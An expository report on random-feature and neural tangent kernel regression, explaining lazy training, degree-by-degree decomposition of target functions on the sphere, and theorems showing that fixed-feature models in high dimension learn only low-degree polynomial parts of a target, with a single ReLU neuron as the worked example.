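# Random features and neural tangent kernel regression: why fixed-feature models leave part of a target function unlearned

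## The two models and how a target function is split by degree

Random-feature regression and neural tangent regression both fit a function to data using a weighted sum of features, which are nonlinear functions of the input. Each method generates a large set of features at random, freezes them, and uses the data only to choose the weights. Such methods are called fixed-feature models. In a neural network, by contrast, training also changes the features.

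Fixed-feature models drew interest around 2007 as a substitute for slower statistical methods. From 2018 on, theorists found conditions under which a very wide neural network changes its features so little during training that a fixed-feature model predicts its output. This raised the hope that the simpler model would explain why neural networks generalise, meaning why they predict well on inputs outside their training data. In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) grant that networks differ from their linear counterparts in important ways, but hold that we can still learn much from the linear theory. One difference is that, when inputs have many coordinates, a fixed-feature model learns only the part of a function that low-degree polynomials can express.

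### Regression, test error and ridge regression

A regression problem starts from n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Each input xᵢ is a vector of d numbers. Each label yᵢ equals f*(xᵢ) plus random noise of mean zero, where f* is the unknown target function. The aim is a function f that lies close to f* on new inputs, and its test error measures how close:

R(f) = E[(f*(x) − f(x))²],

where E stands for the average over a fresh random input x. A new label also carries noise of its own, which no method can predict, so R leaves it out. The training error is the average of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² over the n examples, and it can be zero while the test error is large. A natural yardstick is the best constant guess, the mean of f*, whose test error is the variance of f*. A method that does no better has learned nothing useful.

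Suppose now that φ(x) is a vector of p features and that f(x) = ⟨b, φ(x)⟩, an inner product with a coefficient vector b. Ridge regression chooses the b that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨b, φ(xᵢ)⟩)² + λ‖b‖².

The penalty λ keeps the coefficients small. If p exceeds n, many vectors b typically fit the examples exactly, and letting λ shrink to zero selects the shortest of them. The minimisation has a closed solution. With K for the n × n matrix whose entries are ⟨φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)⟩, and y for the vector of labels,

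f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ ⟨φ(xᵢ), φ(x)⟩, where c = (K + λI)⁻¹ y.

The features enter this formula only through inner products, so the feature vector can be replaced by the kernel K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, which measures how similar two inputs are. The feature list can even be infinite, provided the kernel is computable. Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression in this form. Equivalently, it minimises Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖² over all linear combinations f of the features, where ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest coefficient vector that produces f.

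### Two models inside one network

A two-layer neural network with N neurons computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), with i running from 1 to N.

Each neuron projects the input onto its own weight vector wᵢ, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ (the activation), multiplies the result by aᵢ, and adds it to the output. The most common activation is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, σ(t) = max(t, 0). Its derivative σ′ is 1 for positive t and 0 for negative t.

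Training starts from random weights aᵢ⁰ and wᵢ⁰. If the weights then move only slightly, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the result:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σᵢ (aᵢ − aᵢ⁰) σ(⟨wᵢ⁰, x⟩) + Σᵢ aᵢ⁰ ⟨wᵢ − wᵢ⁰, x⟩ σ′(⟨wᵢ⁰, x⟩).

Here f₀ is the network at initialization. Each sum defines one of the two models, in the notation of *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020). The first sum comes from changing the output weights and gives the random-feature (RF) model. Its features are the N numbers σ(⟨wᵢ⁰, x⟩), one per neuron, each with one trainable coefficient, so the model has p = N parameters. The second sum comes from changing the first-layer weights and gives the neural tangent (NT) model. Each neuron contributes a vector of features, x·σ′(⟨wᵢ⁰, x⟩), with d trainable coefficients, so the model has p = Nd parameters. With 1,000 neurons and inputs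 of dimension 100, the RF model has 1,000 parameters and the NT model has 100,000.

With ReLU activations, each neuron in the NT model divides the input space in half along a random hyperplane, and training chooses one linear function for the half where the neuron is active. Both models are linear in their coefficients but not in x, because their features are nonlinear functions of x that training cannot change. Many papers use "neural tangent" for the RF and NT sums together. Ghorbani and colleagues separate them because the RF part has far fewer parameters, and this report does the same.

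The RF model is older than this derivation. Ghorbani and colleagues trace it to work by Radford Neal in 1996, but it became a practical tool with *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007), which aimed to speed up kernel methods. These methods handle an n × n matrix, which takes a great deal of computation when n is large. Rahimi and Recht replaced the kernel with an average over random cosines √2 cos(⟨ω, x⟩ + b), with ω drawn from the kernel's Fourier transform and b uniform between 0 and 2π, and ran ordinary ridge regression on these features. On a classification dataset of 32,000 cases, 500 such features gave 14.9% error after 9 seconds of training. An exact support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier, gave 15.1% after 7 minutes. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008) extended the idea to banks of arbitrary random nonlinearities,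 which include the two-layer network with a frozen first layer.

### When training stays close to the expansion

A Taylor expansion is accurate near its centre, so its accuracy during training depends on how far the weights move. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that this distance depends on the scale of the output. Suppose h(w) is a smooth model whose output is zero at the start, and we train αh(w) for some large constant α. Because α multiplies the effect of any weight change, the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/α to change the output by a fixed amount. The second-order term of the expansion is then of order α × (1/α)² = 1/α, which goes to zero as α grows.

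A model with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose gradient descent trains h(w) = w + w²/2 from w = 0 towards an output of 1. The full model stops at w ≈ 0.732, while the linearised model, which is just w, stops at w = 1. If the output is multiplied by α = 100 and the target stays at 1, the full model stops at w ≈ 0.00995 and the linearised one at w = 0.01. The gap between the two weights falls from about 27% of the linearised value to about 0.5%.

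For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues condense the argument into one number,

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²,

where w₀ is the starting point, y* the desired output, and Dh and D²h the first and second derivatives of the model. A small κ means that the loss can fall a long way before the derivative Dh, and with it the features, changes noticeably. In the one-weight example κ is 1 before the rescaling and 0.01 after it. They also proved that, over a fixed training time and from zero initial output, the weights of the rescaled model move by O(1/α) and its output stays within O(1/α) of the linearised model's. Their name for this behaviour is lazy training; the kernel regime is another name for the same thing.

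The initial output should be zero because a large α would otherwise make the starting error very large. One way to ensure this is to create the neurons in pairs with equal first-layer weights and opposite output weights, so that each pair cancels.

How does width come into this? Put a factor α(N) in front of the network's sum over neurons. If each neuron's output averages to zero over the random initialisation, Chizat and colleagues show that κ is at most of order 1/√N + 1/(N·α(N)). With α(N) = 1/√N, a usual choice in the theory of wide networks, both terms vanish as N grows and training becomes lazy. With α(N) = 1/N the second term stays put, and the neurons can go on moving however many there are. So great width does not by itself produce lazy training; width together with a particular scaling does. Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, presents a version for finite networks with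 Gaussian inputs and fixed output weights of ±1, so that only the first layer trains, under an output factor γ/√N. Up to a constant, the gap between the network and its NT model is at most

(1/γ)·√(n²/(Nd)) + (1/γ²)·√(n⁵/(Nd⁴)).

The bound shrinks as γ or N increases. It grows with the number of samples, because the weights must move further to fit more labels.

### The kernels at infinite width

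The RF model with N neurons has the kernel (1/N) Σᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) σ(⟨wᵢ, x′⟩), once a factor 1/√N scales the features. This is an average over independent random vectors wᵢ. By the law of large numbers it settles on its expected value as N grows, and ridge regression on the random features turns into kernel ridge regression. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, describe the RF model on this ground as a finite-rank approximation to a kernel method. The same reasoning applies to the NT model. For weight vectors w uniform on the unit sphere, the two limits are

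K_RF(x, x′) = E[σ(⟨w, x⟩) σ(⟨w, x′⟩)],

K_NT(x, x′) = (⟨x, x′⟩/d) · E[σ′(⟨w, x⟩) σ′(⟨w, x′⟩)],

with the average taken over w. For the ReLU both have explicit formulas, which Chizat and colleagues give for general weights. If the inputs have length √d and φ is the angle between x and x′, the formulas reduce to

K_RF = ((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ) / 2π and K_NT = (π − φ) cos φ / 2π.

The second kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of the first layer. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the name and the general theory, which covers networks of any depth with all layers trained. For a two-layer network, the kernel in that paper is a weighted sum of the two kernels above.

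Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite width, the NTK does not depend on the random draw of the initial weights and stays constant throughout training. They explain that the network still learns because the vanishingly small changes in many hidden neurons' activations together move the output. With a constant kernel and squared loss, training follows a linear differential equation. The error splits into components, one for each eigenfunction of the kernel, and a component with eigenvalue s decays as e^(−st) with training time t, so components with small eigenvalues take very long to fit. If the starting output is zero and training runs to convergence, the result is kernel ridge regression with λ → 0.

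Both ReLU kernels depend only on the angle between the two inputs. Rotating the whole dataset therefore leaves every kernel value unchanged, so the kernels treat all input directions alike. The same invariance holds for other activations and for fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian initial weights. It is a disadvantage when the target depends on one particular direction.

### Splitting a function by degree

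To state exactly what such a model learns, we have to specify a distribution of inputs. The standard choice is x uniform on the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. Each coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1, and for large d it is close to a standard Gaussian variable. Real images and texts are not distributed this way, but the choice simplifies the mathematics because every function on the sphere with finite mean square splits into polynomial parts that a rotation-invariant kernel does not mix.

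The degree-k part of a function f is the best mean-square approximation to f by a polynomial of degree at most k, minus the best approximation by a polynomial of degree at most k − 1. The degree-0 part is the mean, the degree-1 part is a linear function ⟨β, x⟩, and the degree-2 part combines terms such as x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂². Parts of different degree are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero, so the variance of f is the sum of the mean squares of its parts from degree 1 upwards. The notation P>ℓ f stands for the sum of all parts above degree ℓ.

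Pinning down one degree-k part takes B(d, k) coefficients. Ghorbani and colleagues give the classical formula

B(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) · C(k + d − 3, k − 1) for k ≥ 1,

where C denotes the binomial coefficient. For d = 100 it yields 100 coefficients at degree 1, then 5,049 at degree 2 and 171,600 at degree 3. One can check the second number by hand. There are 5,050 products xᵢxⱼ of two coordinates, counting squares, but the squares sum to d everywhere on the sphere, so one combination is a constant and drops out. In the same way, 171,700 cubic monomials lose the 100 combinations xᵢ(x₁² + … + x₁₀₀²), which are linear functions in disguise. For large d the count grows like dᵏ/k!.

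Many of the theorems concern single-index targets, f*(x) = g(⟨w*, x⟩), which depend on the input through one unknown direction w* of unit length. For these the split reduces to a calculation in one variable. The Hermite polynomials are

He₀ = 1, He₁ = t, He₂ = t² − 1, He₃ = t³ − 3t, He₄ = t⁴ − 6t² + 3,

and so on. For a standard Gaussian variable G, the product of two different ones averages to zero, and the square of Heₖ averages to k!. The k-th Hermite coefficient of g is μₖ = E[g(G) Heₖ(G)]. As d grows, the degree-k part of the target approaches (μₖ/k!)·Heₖ(⟨w*, x⟩), and its mean square approaches μₖ²/k!.

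### A single ReLU neuron

The running example is the simplest network there is, one ReLU neuron:

f*(x) = max(⟨w*, x⟩, 0).

Its Hermite coefficients need only averages of powers of G over the positive half-line. For the first to the fifth power these are 1/√(2π), 1/2, 2/√(2π), 3/2 and 8/√(2π). Multiplying the ReLU by a Hermite polynomial raises each power by one, so:

- μ₀ = 1/√(2π) and μ₁ = 1/2
- μ₂ = (2 − 1)/√(2π) = 1/√(2π)
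- μ₃ = 3/2 − 3 · 1/2 = 0
- μ₄ = (8 − 6 · 2 + 3)/√(2π) = −1/√(2π)

The mean square of the ReLU is 1/2 and its squared mean is 1/(2π), so the variance split among degrees 1 and higher is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.3408.

| Degree k | Coefficients to fit at d = 100 | Mean square of the part, μₖ²/k! | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1/4 = 0.2500 | 73.3% |
| 2 | 5,049 | 1/(4π) ≈ 0.0796 | 23.3% |
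| 3 | 171,600 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 1/(48π) ≈ 0.0066 | 1.9% |
| 5 and above | | ≈ 0.0046 | 1.4% |

These shares are for the limit of large d, but they are already accurate at d = 100, where the linear share is about 0.2 percentage points higher.

The cubic part is missing because the ReLU, max(t, 0) = t/2 + |t|/2, is the sum of a linear function and an even one, so all its odd parts from degree 3 on are zero. (Ghorbani and colleagues mistakenly write in a remark that the even coefficients vanish instead, which contradicts their own formula for σ′.) The even parts continue indefinitely, so no polynomial captures the neuron completely. The closed formula in *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) implies that the share above degree ℓ falls roughly as ℓ^(−3/2).

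*Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022) points out that the activation's Hermite coefficients also matter, because they help determine the NTK. An RF or NT model built from plain ReLUs is again a linear function plus an even one, so it can't represent a cubic part, however many neurons it has. Ghorbani and colleagues avoid this limitation in their simulations by shifting the activation to max(t − 0.5, 0). The limitation doesn't affect the running example, because its target has no cubic part.

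Which of the parts in the table does a fixed-feature model recover from a given number of samples n and neurons N? A model that captured only the linear part would have a test error of 26.7% of the variance, and one that also captured the quadratic part would have 3.3%. Counting coefficients suggests that an RF model with 1,000 neurons at d = 100 can capture the linear part but not the quadratic part, since it has more than enough parameters for the 100 linear coefficients and too few for the 5,049 quadratic ones. This count isn't conclusive, because the quadratic part of this target is a single function, fixed by the 100 numbers in w*, and a model could conceivably capture it without being able to represent every other quadratic function.

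## Theorems with unlimited data: what a limited number of random features can represent

With unlimited data, a fixed-feature model makes only one kind of error. Regression finds the best possible coefficients, and what remains is the part of the target that no combination of the features can match. This remainder is the approximation error. For the RF model it equals

R_RF(f*) = min E[(f*(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩))²],

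where the minimum runs over all coefficients a₁, …, a_N. The NT model has a corresponding minimum, R_NT(f*). Both numbers depend on the random draw of the features, and no amount of data brings the test error below them. Ghorbani and colleagues worked out both for large d. Their theorems show that counting coefficients is a reliable guide to what the models capture, even for a target that a single direction w* determines.

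### The two theorems

The inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius √d, and the first-layer weights wᵢ are independent and uniform on the unit sphere. Let ‖g‖₂² be the mean square E[g(x)²] of a function g, and let P≤ℓ f* be the sum of the target's parts up to degree ℓ.

Theorem 1 concerns the RF model. Suppose that N ≤ d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some whole number ℓ and some δ > 0. Then, with probability approaching 1 as d grows,

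R_RF(f*) ≈ R_RF(P≤ℓ f*) + ‖P>ℓ f*‖₂²,

with a discrepancy smaller than any fixed fraction of ‖f*‖₂ · ‖P>ℓ f*‖₂. The last term is the whole mean square of the target above degree ℓ, so the features make no headway on that part. Suppose also that N grows faster than d^ℓ and that the activation has nonzero Hermite coefficients up to degree ℓ. The first term is then a vanishing fraction of ‖P≤ℓ f*‖₂². Between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) neurons, therefore, the RF model captures the target up to degree ℓ and nothing above it.

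Theorem 2 gives the corresponding result for the NT model, with the degree raised by one. If N grows faster than d^ℓ but more slowly than d^(ℓ+1), the model captures the part of f* of degree at most ℓ + 1, and R_NT(f*) approaches ‖P>ℓ+1 f*‖₂².

Even very simple targets can be too complex for an RF model to approximate. The function x₁² − x₂² depends on only two coordinates, but when d is large, an RF model with d^1.9 neurons does no better on it than the constant 0. An NT model of the same width approximates this function well, but does no better than the constant 0 on a purely cubic target.

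### Why the high-degree part stays out of reach

The output of a single random neuron has a degree-k part, and so does the target. For any fixed target, the squared correlation between these two parts, averaged over the neuron's random direction, is exactly 1/B(d, k), where B(d, k) is the number of coefficients at degree k. At d = 100, this average is 1/100 for the linear parts, 1/5,049 for the quadratic parts and 1/171,600 for the cubic parts. It falls so fast because two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, and the correlation between the degree-k parts of two neurons shrinks roughly like the k-th power of the cosine.

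Many neurons together can do more, but N features span at most N dimensions. In *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, Hsu (2025) gives a short proof of the resulting lower bound on error and traces the argument back at least to work by Andrew Barron in 1993. Suppose M functions are orthonormal, meaning that each has mean square 1 and the product of any two averages to zero. If a method uses an r-dimensional space fixed before the target is known, its mean-square error, averaged over the M functions, is at least 1 − r/M. With 1,000 features at d = 100, the average error is at least 80% on an orthonormal set of 5,049 quadratic functions and at least 99.4% on one of 171,600 cubic functions.

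An average over many functions doesn't rule out that one particular function is easy. Symmetry closes this gap, as Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, explain for a related problem. On the sphere the step is short. Rotating all the weight vectors together produces another draw that is just as likely, so a target and its rotated copies have the same average error. Moreover, the degree-k functions contain no smaller linear space that every rotation maps to itself. A standard result of algebra, Schur's lemma, then implies that the features capture the same average fraction cₖ of every degree-k function. It also removes any interaction between different degrees from the average, which leaves

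E[R_RF(f*)] = Σₖ (1 − cₖ) · ‖Pₖ f*‖₂², with cₖ ≤ N/B(d, k).

Here Pₖ f* is the degree-k part of the target, and the expectation is over the random draw of the features. Since B(d, k) never decreases as k grows, the features capture on average at most a fraction N/B(d, ℓ+1) of the part of the target above degree ℓ. B(d, ℓ+1) is close to d^(ℓ+1)/(ℓ+1)!, so this fraction is close to zero when N is much smaller than d^(ℓ+1). The NT model's features span up to Nd dimensions, so the same argument gives cₖ ≤ Nd/B(d, k) for that model.

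Ghorbani and colleagues get the same ratio, up to a factor of 2, from a longer argument that works directly with the features. They collect the overlaps between the N features and the high-degree part of the target in a vector V, and the overlaps among the features in an N × N matrix U. The amount of the high-degree part that the features capture is then VᵀU⁻¹V. The entries of V are tiny, but this quantity could still be large if the features were almost linearly dependent. U⁻¹ would then be huge, and enormous coefficients of opposite sign could turn a tiny overlap into a good fit.

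Most of the proof is devoted to ruling this out. The high-degree parts of different neurons are nearly orthogonal to one another, which keeps the eigenvalues of U well above zero. To show this, the proof has to control all the pairwise correlations at once, which it does by counting closed paths among the neurons. *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025) obtains bounds of this kind as a corollary of a more general theorem.

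### Each fixed target, and the worst one

Many approximation theorems concern the worst function in a class. Hsu and colleagues begin with such an argument, which proves that random ReLUs fail to approximate most members of a large family of sine waves but doesn't identify which ones. Theorems 1 and 2 instead give the error for each target separately, because the features are drawn independently of the target, with all directions equally likely.

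However, the target must be fixed before the random features are drawn. A target chosen afterward could be one of the N random neurons, which the RF model fits perfectly, or one selected to be especially hard for those features, as in a concurrent lower bound by Yehudai and Shamir. When the direction w* is fixed beforehand, the particular draw makes almost no difference. At d = 100, the closest of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.3 with w*, and the quadratic part of the corresponding neuron explains about 1% of the quadratic part of the target.

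### How the low-degree part gets in

The proof of the other half of Theorem 1 uses averaging. Ghorbani and colleagues give neuron i the coefficient α(wᵢ)/N, choosing the function α so that the average of α(w)σ(⟨w, x⟩) over all directions w is exactly P≤ℓ f*. The network's output is then a sample mean over N random directions, and its mean-square sampling error shrinks like 1/N. Least squares does at least as well as these hand-picked coefficients.

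Their calculation bounds the average error on the degree-k part by

B(d, k)/(N·sₖ)

times the mean square of that part, where sₖ is the share of the activation's own mean square that sits at degree k. For the plain ReLU, s₁ is 1/2 and s₂ is about 0.16. The guarantee for quadratic functions therefore becomes useful only when N exceeds B(d, 2) by a factor of more than 6. An activation with little weight at some degree needs many more neurons to reach it, and one with no weight there never does.

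### Equal neurons and equal parameters

In the running example, the target is a ReLU neuron with d = 100. With 1,000 = d^1.5 neurons, the RF model falls under Theorem 1 with ℓ = 1. It captures the linear part of the target and misses the rest, which has a mean square of about 0.091, or 26.7% of the variance. The NT model with 1,000 neurons also captures the quadratic part, so the part it misses has a mean square of about 0.011, or 3.3% of the variance.

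This comparison favours the NT model, which trains 100,000 coefficients while the RF model trains 1,000. An RF model with 100,000 = d^2.5 neurons trains as many coefficients as the NT model. Theorem 1 then applies with ℓ = 2 and gives the same limiting error as the NT model, 3.3%.

These are limits for large d. The counting argument and the averaging argument hold at every d, so together they bound the average error at d = 100 from above and below. The table gives these bounds for features built from plain ReLUs, as percentages of the target's variance.

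| Model | Neurons N | Parameters p | Limiting error | Bounds on the average error at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF | 1,000 | 1,000 | 26.7% | 22% to 41% |
| NT | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3.3% | 3% to 7% |
| RF | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3.3% | 3% to 11% |

The first row can fall below its limit because 1,000 features can represent the 100 linear functions and up to 18% of the quadratic ones. The upper bounds are loose because they come from hand-picked coefficients, but they still separate the small RF model from the other two.

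In general, the highest polynomial degree that either model can fit depends on p. Plotted against log p / log d, the error follows the same curve for both models, dropping near each whole number as the model becomes able to fit the next degree. At equal width, the NT model can fit one degree more because each neuron contributes d coefficients instead of one. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the two models have the same approximation error at equal p, except in the special case of quadratic targets with N/d held fixed, where the RF model has some advantage.

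The NT model needs less computation per prediction, however. Each neuron in both models computes the inner product ⟨wᵢ, x⟩, which takes d multiplications. The RF model has p neurons, so one prediction takes on the order of pd operations. The NT model has only p/d neurons, and each computes a second inner product, of x with its own trained coefficients, so one prediction takes on the order of p operations. With 100,000 parameters and d = 100, the RF model needs about 10 million multiplications and the NT model about 200,000.

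### Which activations work

The floor in Theorem 1 holds for almost any activation σ, as long as the neurons' directions are drawn uniformly at random. The activation only needs a finite mean square on the sphere, and it may change with d.

For the NT model, Ghorbani and colleagues require more of the activation. Its derivative σ′ must not grow too fast, and two of the Hermite coefficients of σ′, at degree 2ℓ + 7 or above, must be nonzero and satisfy an inequality that excludes special cases. Common activations meet these conditions. The proof uses the inequality to bound the matrix U, but the counting argument does not need it.

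Capturing the low-degree part requires stronger conditions on σ. The RF model needs nonzero Hermite coefficients μₖ(σ) for every k up to ℓ, and the NT model needs them for every k up to ℓ + 1. For example, if σ is a polynomial of degree 2, every RF model built from it is a polynomial of degree at most 2, whatever its width.

The plain ReLU fails the condition at odd degrees from 3 up, because its coefficients there are zero. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect on the circle, using 2,000 ReLU neurons with a frozen first layer and 51 data points. Given data from cos 3θ, the model passed through every point but fitted poorly between them, because it could use only even frequencies. This problem did not occur with data from cos 4θ.

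A bias term repairs the defect. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) points out that adding one is equivalent to appending a constant coordinate to every input. Shifting the activation to max(t − u₀, 0) has a similar effect, and its Hermite coefficients from degree 2 up have a simple form:

μₖ = Heₖ₋₂(u₀) · e^(−u₀²/2)/√(2π).

A coefficient vanishes only if u₀ is a root of a Hermite polynomial. At u₀ = 0, the coefficients for every odd k from 3 up vanish, and at u₀ = 1, the coefficient for k = 4 vanishes, since He₂(1) = 0. No coefficient vanishes at the shift of 0.5 that Ghorbani and colleagues use in their simulations, because Hermite polynomials have integer coefficients and a leading coefficient of 1, so their only rational roots are integers.

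### Universal approximation

The error floor is compatible with random features being universal approximators. For a fixed dimension d and a suitable activation, the approximation error of both models goes to zero as N grows, as Ghorbani and colleagues state in their abstract. The floor applies when N is below a given power of d. If d stays fixed while N grows, N eventually passes d^ℓ for each ℓ, so the floor falls in steps towards zero.

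The number of features needed to cover each further degree grows with the dimension. In three dimensions, degree k has only 2k + 1 independent functions, so 1,000 features are enough in number to cover all degrees up to 30. In 100 dimensions, they are too few for degree 2 alone. For the ReLU neuron at d = 100, the error stays near 3.3% until the model can represent the degree-4 part, which has 4.4 million coefficients. The next part, of degree 6, has 1.6 billion.

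Classical theory, which treats d as a constant, gives little information about this range. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a bound for two-layer networks in which the worst-case error over functions with r derivatives falls as N^(−r/(d−1)), with unspecified constants that depend on d. For r = 1, d = 100 and a million neurons, that factor is 0.87. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) similarly contrasts the older view of random features as a kernel approximation with the setting in which N and d are both large.

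Hsu and colleagues cover both settings with one formula. They consider functions on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ with Lipschitz constant L, which means that the function changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Their features are ReLUs with random directions and random biases. To approximate any such function with root-mean-square error ε, it is enough to have exp(O(m)) features, where m is the smaller of

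(L²/ε²) · log(dε²/L² + 2) and d · log(L²/(ε²d) + 2).

Some functions of this kind require that many features, up to a constant factor in the exponent. If d is fixed and ε goes to zero, the second expression is smaller, and the number of features needed for universal approximation grows like a power of 1/ε with an exponent proportional to d. If ε is fixed and d grows, the first expression is smaller, and the number of features grows like a power of d with an exponent proportional to L²/ε². On the sphere the required number is also a power of d, and the exponent is larger for a smaller tolerated error because the degree is higher.

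## Theorems with unlimited width: what a limited number of samples can teach a kernel

When the number of neurons N goes to infinity and the number of samples n stays finite, the RF and NT models become kernel ridge regression with K_RF and K_NT. With a suitable activation, the approximation error disappears, and only the number of samples limits what the models can learn. Ghorbani and colleagues found that a kernel learns the degree-k part of a target only once n reaches about dᵏ, so the test error, plotted against log n / log d, again falls in steps.

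### A floor for every rotation-invariant kernel

On the sphere of radius √d, a rotation-invariant kernel depends on its two inputs only through their inner product, so K(x, x′) = h(⟨x, x′⟩/d) for some function h of one variable. Suppose a method minimises some loss on the n examples plus the penalty λ‖f‖². Whatever the loss, a standard result called the representer theorem shows that the minimiser has the form

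f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ h(⟨xᵢ, x⟩/d), with i running from 1 to n.

The labels influence only the coefficients aᵢ. Let R_K(f*) be the smallest test error that any coefficients achieve, including coefficients chosen with full knowledge of f*. Theorem 3 of Ghorbani and colleagues concerns this best case. If n ≤ d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some whole number ℓ and some δ > 0, then with probability approaching 1 as d grows,

R_K(f*) ≈ R_K(P≤ℓ f*) + ‖P>ℓ f*‖₂².

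The whole part of the target above degree ℓ stays in the error, just as it did for an RF model with too few neurons. The proof is short because the kernel model can be rewritten as an RF model. Let wᵢ = xᵢ/√d and σ(u) = h(u/√d). The data points are uniform on the sphere of radius √d, so the wᵢ are uniform on the unit sphere, and f becomes Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩). This is an RF model with n neurons, whose random first-layer weights are the rescaled training points. Theorem 1 applies directly because it holds for almost any activation, even one that changes with d.

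The counting bound also holds with the number of samples n in place of the number of neurons N. Averaged over the draw of the data, a kernel method captures at most a fraction n/B(d, k) of the degree-k part. A thousand samples therefore give the same lower bound on the error as a thousand random neurons.

The bound holds even for the best possible coefficients, so no choice of λ or loss can avoid it, even with clean labels. Early stopping can't either, because gradient descent in the kernel regime, started from zero output, produces a weighted sum of the same n functions at every point in training.

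### Why depth makes no difference

The theorem requires only that the kernel be rotation-invariant and have a finite mean square, so it applies to far more than two-layer networks. For example, the infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network of any depth is rotation-invariant if the initial weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and a variance that depends only on the layer. When both inputs are rotated by an orthogonal matrix S, the first layer computes W₁Sx instead of W₁x. Since W₁S has the same distribution as W₁, the joint distribution of the values in all later layers doesn't change. The gradient with respect to W₁ also contains the input as a factor, but that factor enters the NTK only through the inner product ⟨x, x′⟩, which rotation preserves.

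According to Montanari, such a network can therefore fit only linear functions when n ≤ d^1.99, as long as it stays in the kernel regime. Adding layers changes the function h, and with it the constants, but not the power of d. The argument depends on the first layer being fully connected, because a convolutional layer applies its weights to groups of neighbouring coordinates, and a general rotation does not preserve those groups.

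### The kernel's eigenvalues

The floor leaves open whether a kernel method actually learns the part below it. The answer depends on how much weight the kernel gives to each degree. Treat the kernel as an operation on functions that multiplies f(x′) by K(x, x′) and averages over x′. Because of the rotational symmetry, this operation multiplies every degree-k function by the same number ξₖ, the kernel's degree-k eigenvalue. If Yₖ₁, Yₖ₂, … are B(d, k) orthonormal functions of degree k, the kernel splits into

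K(x, x′) = Σₖ ξₖ Σⱼ Yₖⱼ(x) Yₖⱼ(x′).

When x = x′, the inner sum equals B(d, k) at every point of the sphere. Degree k therefore contributes ξₖB(d, k) to the value K(x, x) = h(1). Now expand h in powers, h(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …. The term aₖtᵏ contributes aₖ to h(1), and in high dimension nearly all of this belongs to degree k. The square t², for example, is the constant 1/d plus a pure degree-2 function, so only a fraction 1/d of it leaks down to degree 0. Equating the two contributions gives

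ξₖ ≈ aₖ/B(d, k) ≈ k!·aₖ/dᵏ.

The total weight of degree k does not shrink as d grows, but it is split among about dᵏ/k! directions. For the RF kernel, this weight is aₖ = μₖ²/k!, where μₖ is the activation's Hermite coefficient. With ReLU activations, these weights are the mean squares already computed for the single neuron. Dividing them by B(d, k) at d = 100 gives an eigenvalue of 0.0025 for each linear direction, about 0.000016 for each quadratic one and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ for each direction of degree 4.

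The NT kernel has different coefficients aₖ but the same powers of d. At infinite width, the NT model therefore loses its one-degree advantage, and both models need about dᵏ samples to learn the degree-k part of the target.

These blocks of nearly equal eigenvalues are not peculiar to the sphere. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression*, proved that kernels built as products over independent coordinates, such as a suitably scaled Gaussian kernel on Gaussian inputs, also have about dᵏ eigenvalues of order d⁻ᵏ. (Inputs whose coordinates differ strongly in scale behave differently.)

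### How ridge regression reaches the floor

Theorem 4 of Ghorbani and colleagues supplies the matching upper bound. Let n grow faster than d^ℓ log d but no faster than d^(ℓ+1−δ), and let the labels carry noise of variance τ². Then kernel ridge regression has test error

R(f) ≈ ‖P>ℓ f*‖₂²

for every fixed target and every penalty λ between 0 and λ* = d^ℓ · min ξₖ, where the minimum runs over k ≤ ℓ. The discrepancy is a vanishing fraction of ‖f*‖₂² + τ². Ridge regression thus learns everything that Theorem 3 permits.

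The kernel matrix shows why. Its degree-k part is ξₖYₖYₖᵀ, where Yₖ is the n × B(d, k) matrix with the values of the degree-k functions at the data points. If n is much larger than B(d, k), the columns of Yₖ are nearly orthogonal, and this part has B(d, k) eigenvalues close to nξₖ. If n is much smaller than B(d, k), the rows are nearly orthogonal instead, and the part is close to ξₖB(d, k) times the identity matrix. At such a degree, the kernel finds every data point similar to itself and to no other. Adding up all degrees above ℓ gives

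K ≈ K≤ℓ + κI, where κ = Σₖ ξₖB(d, k) over k > ℓ.

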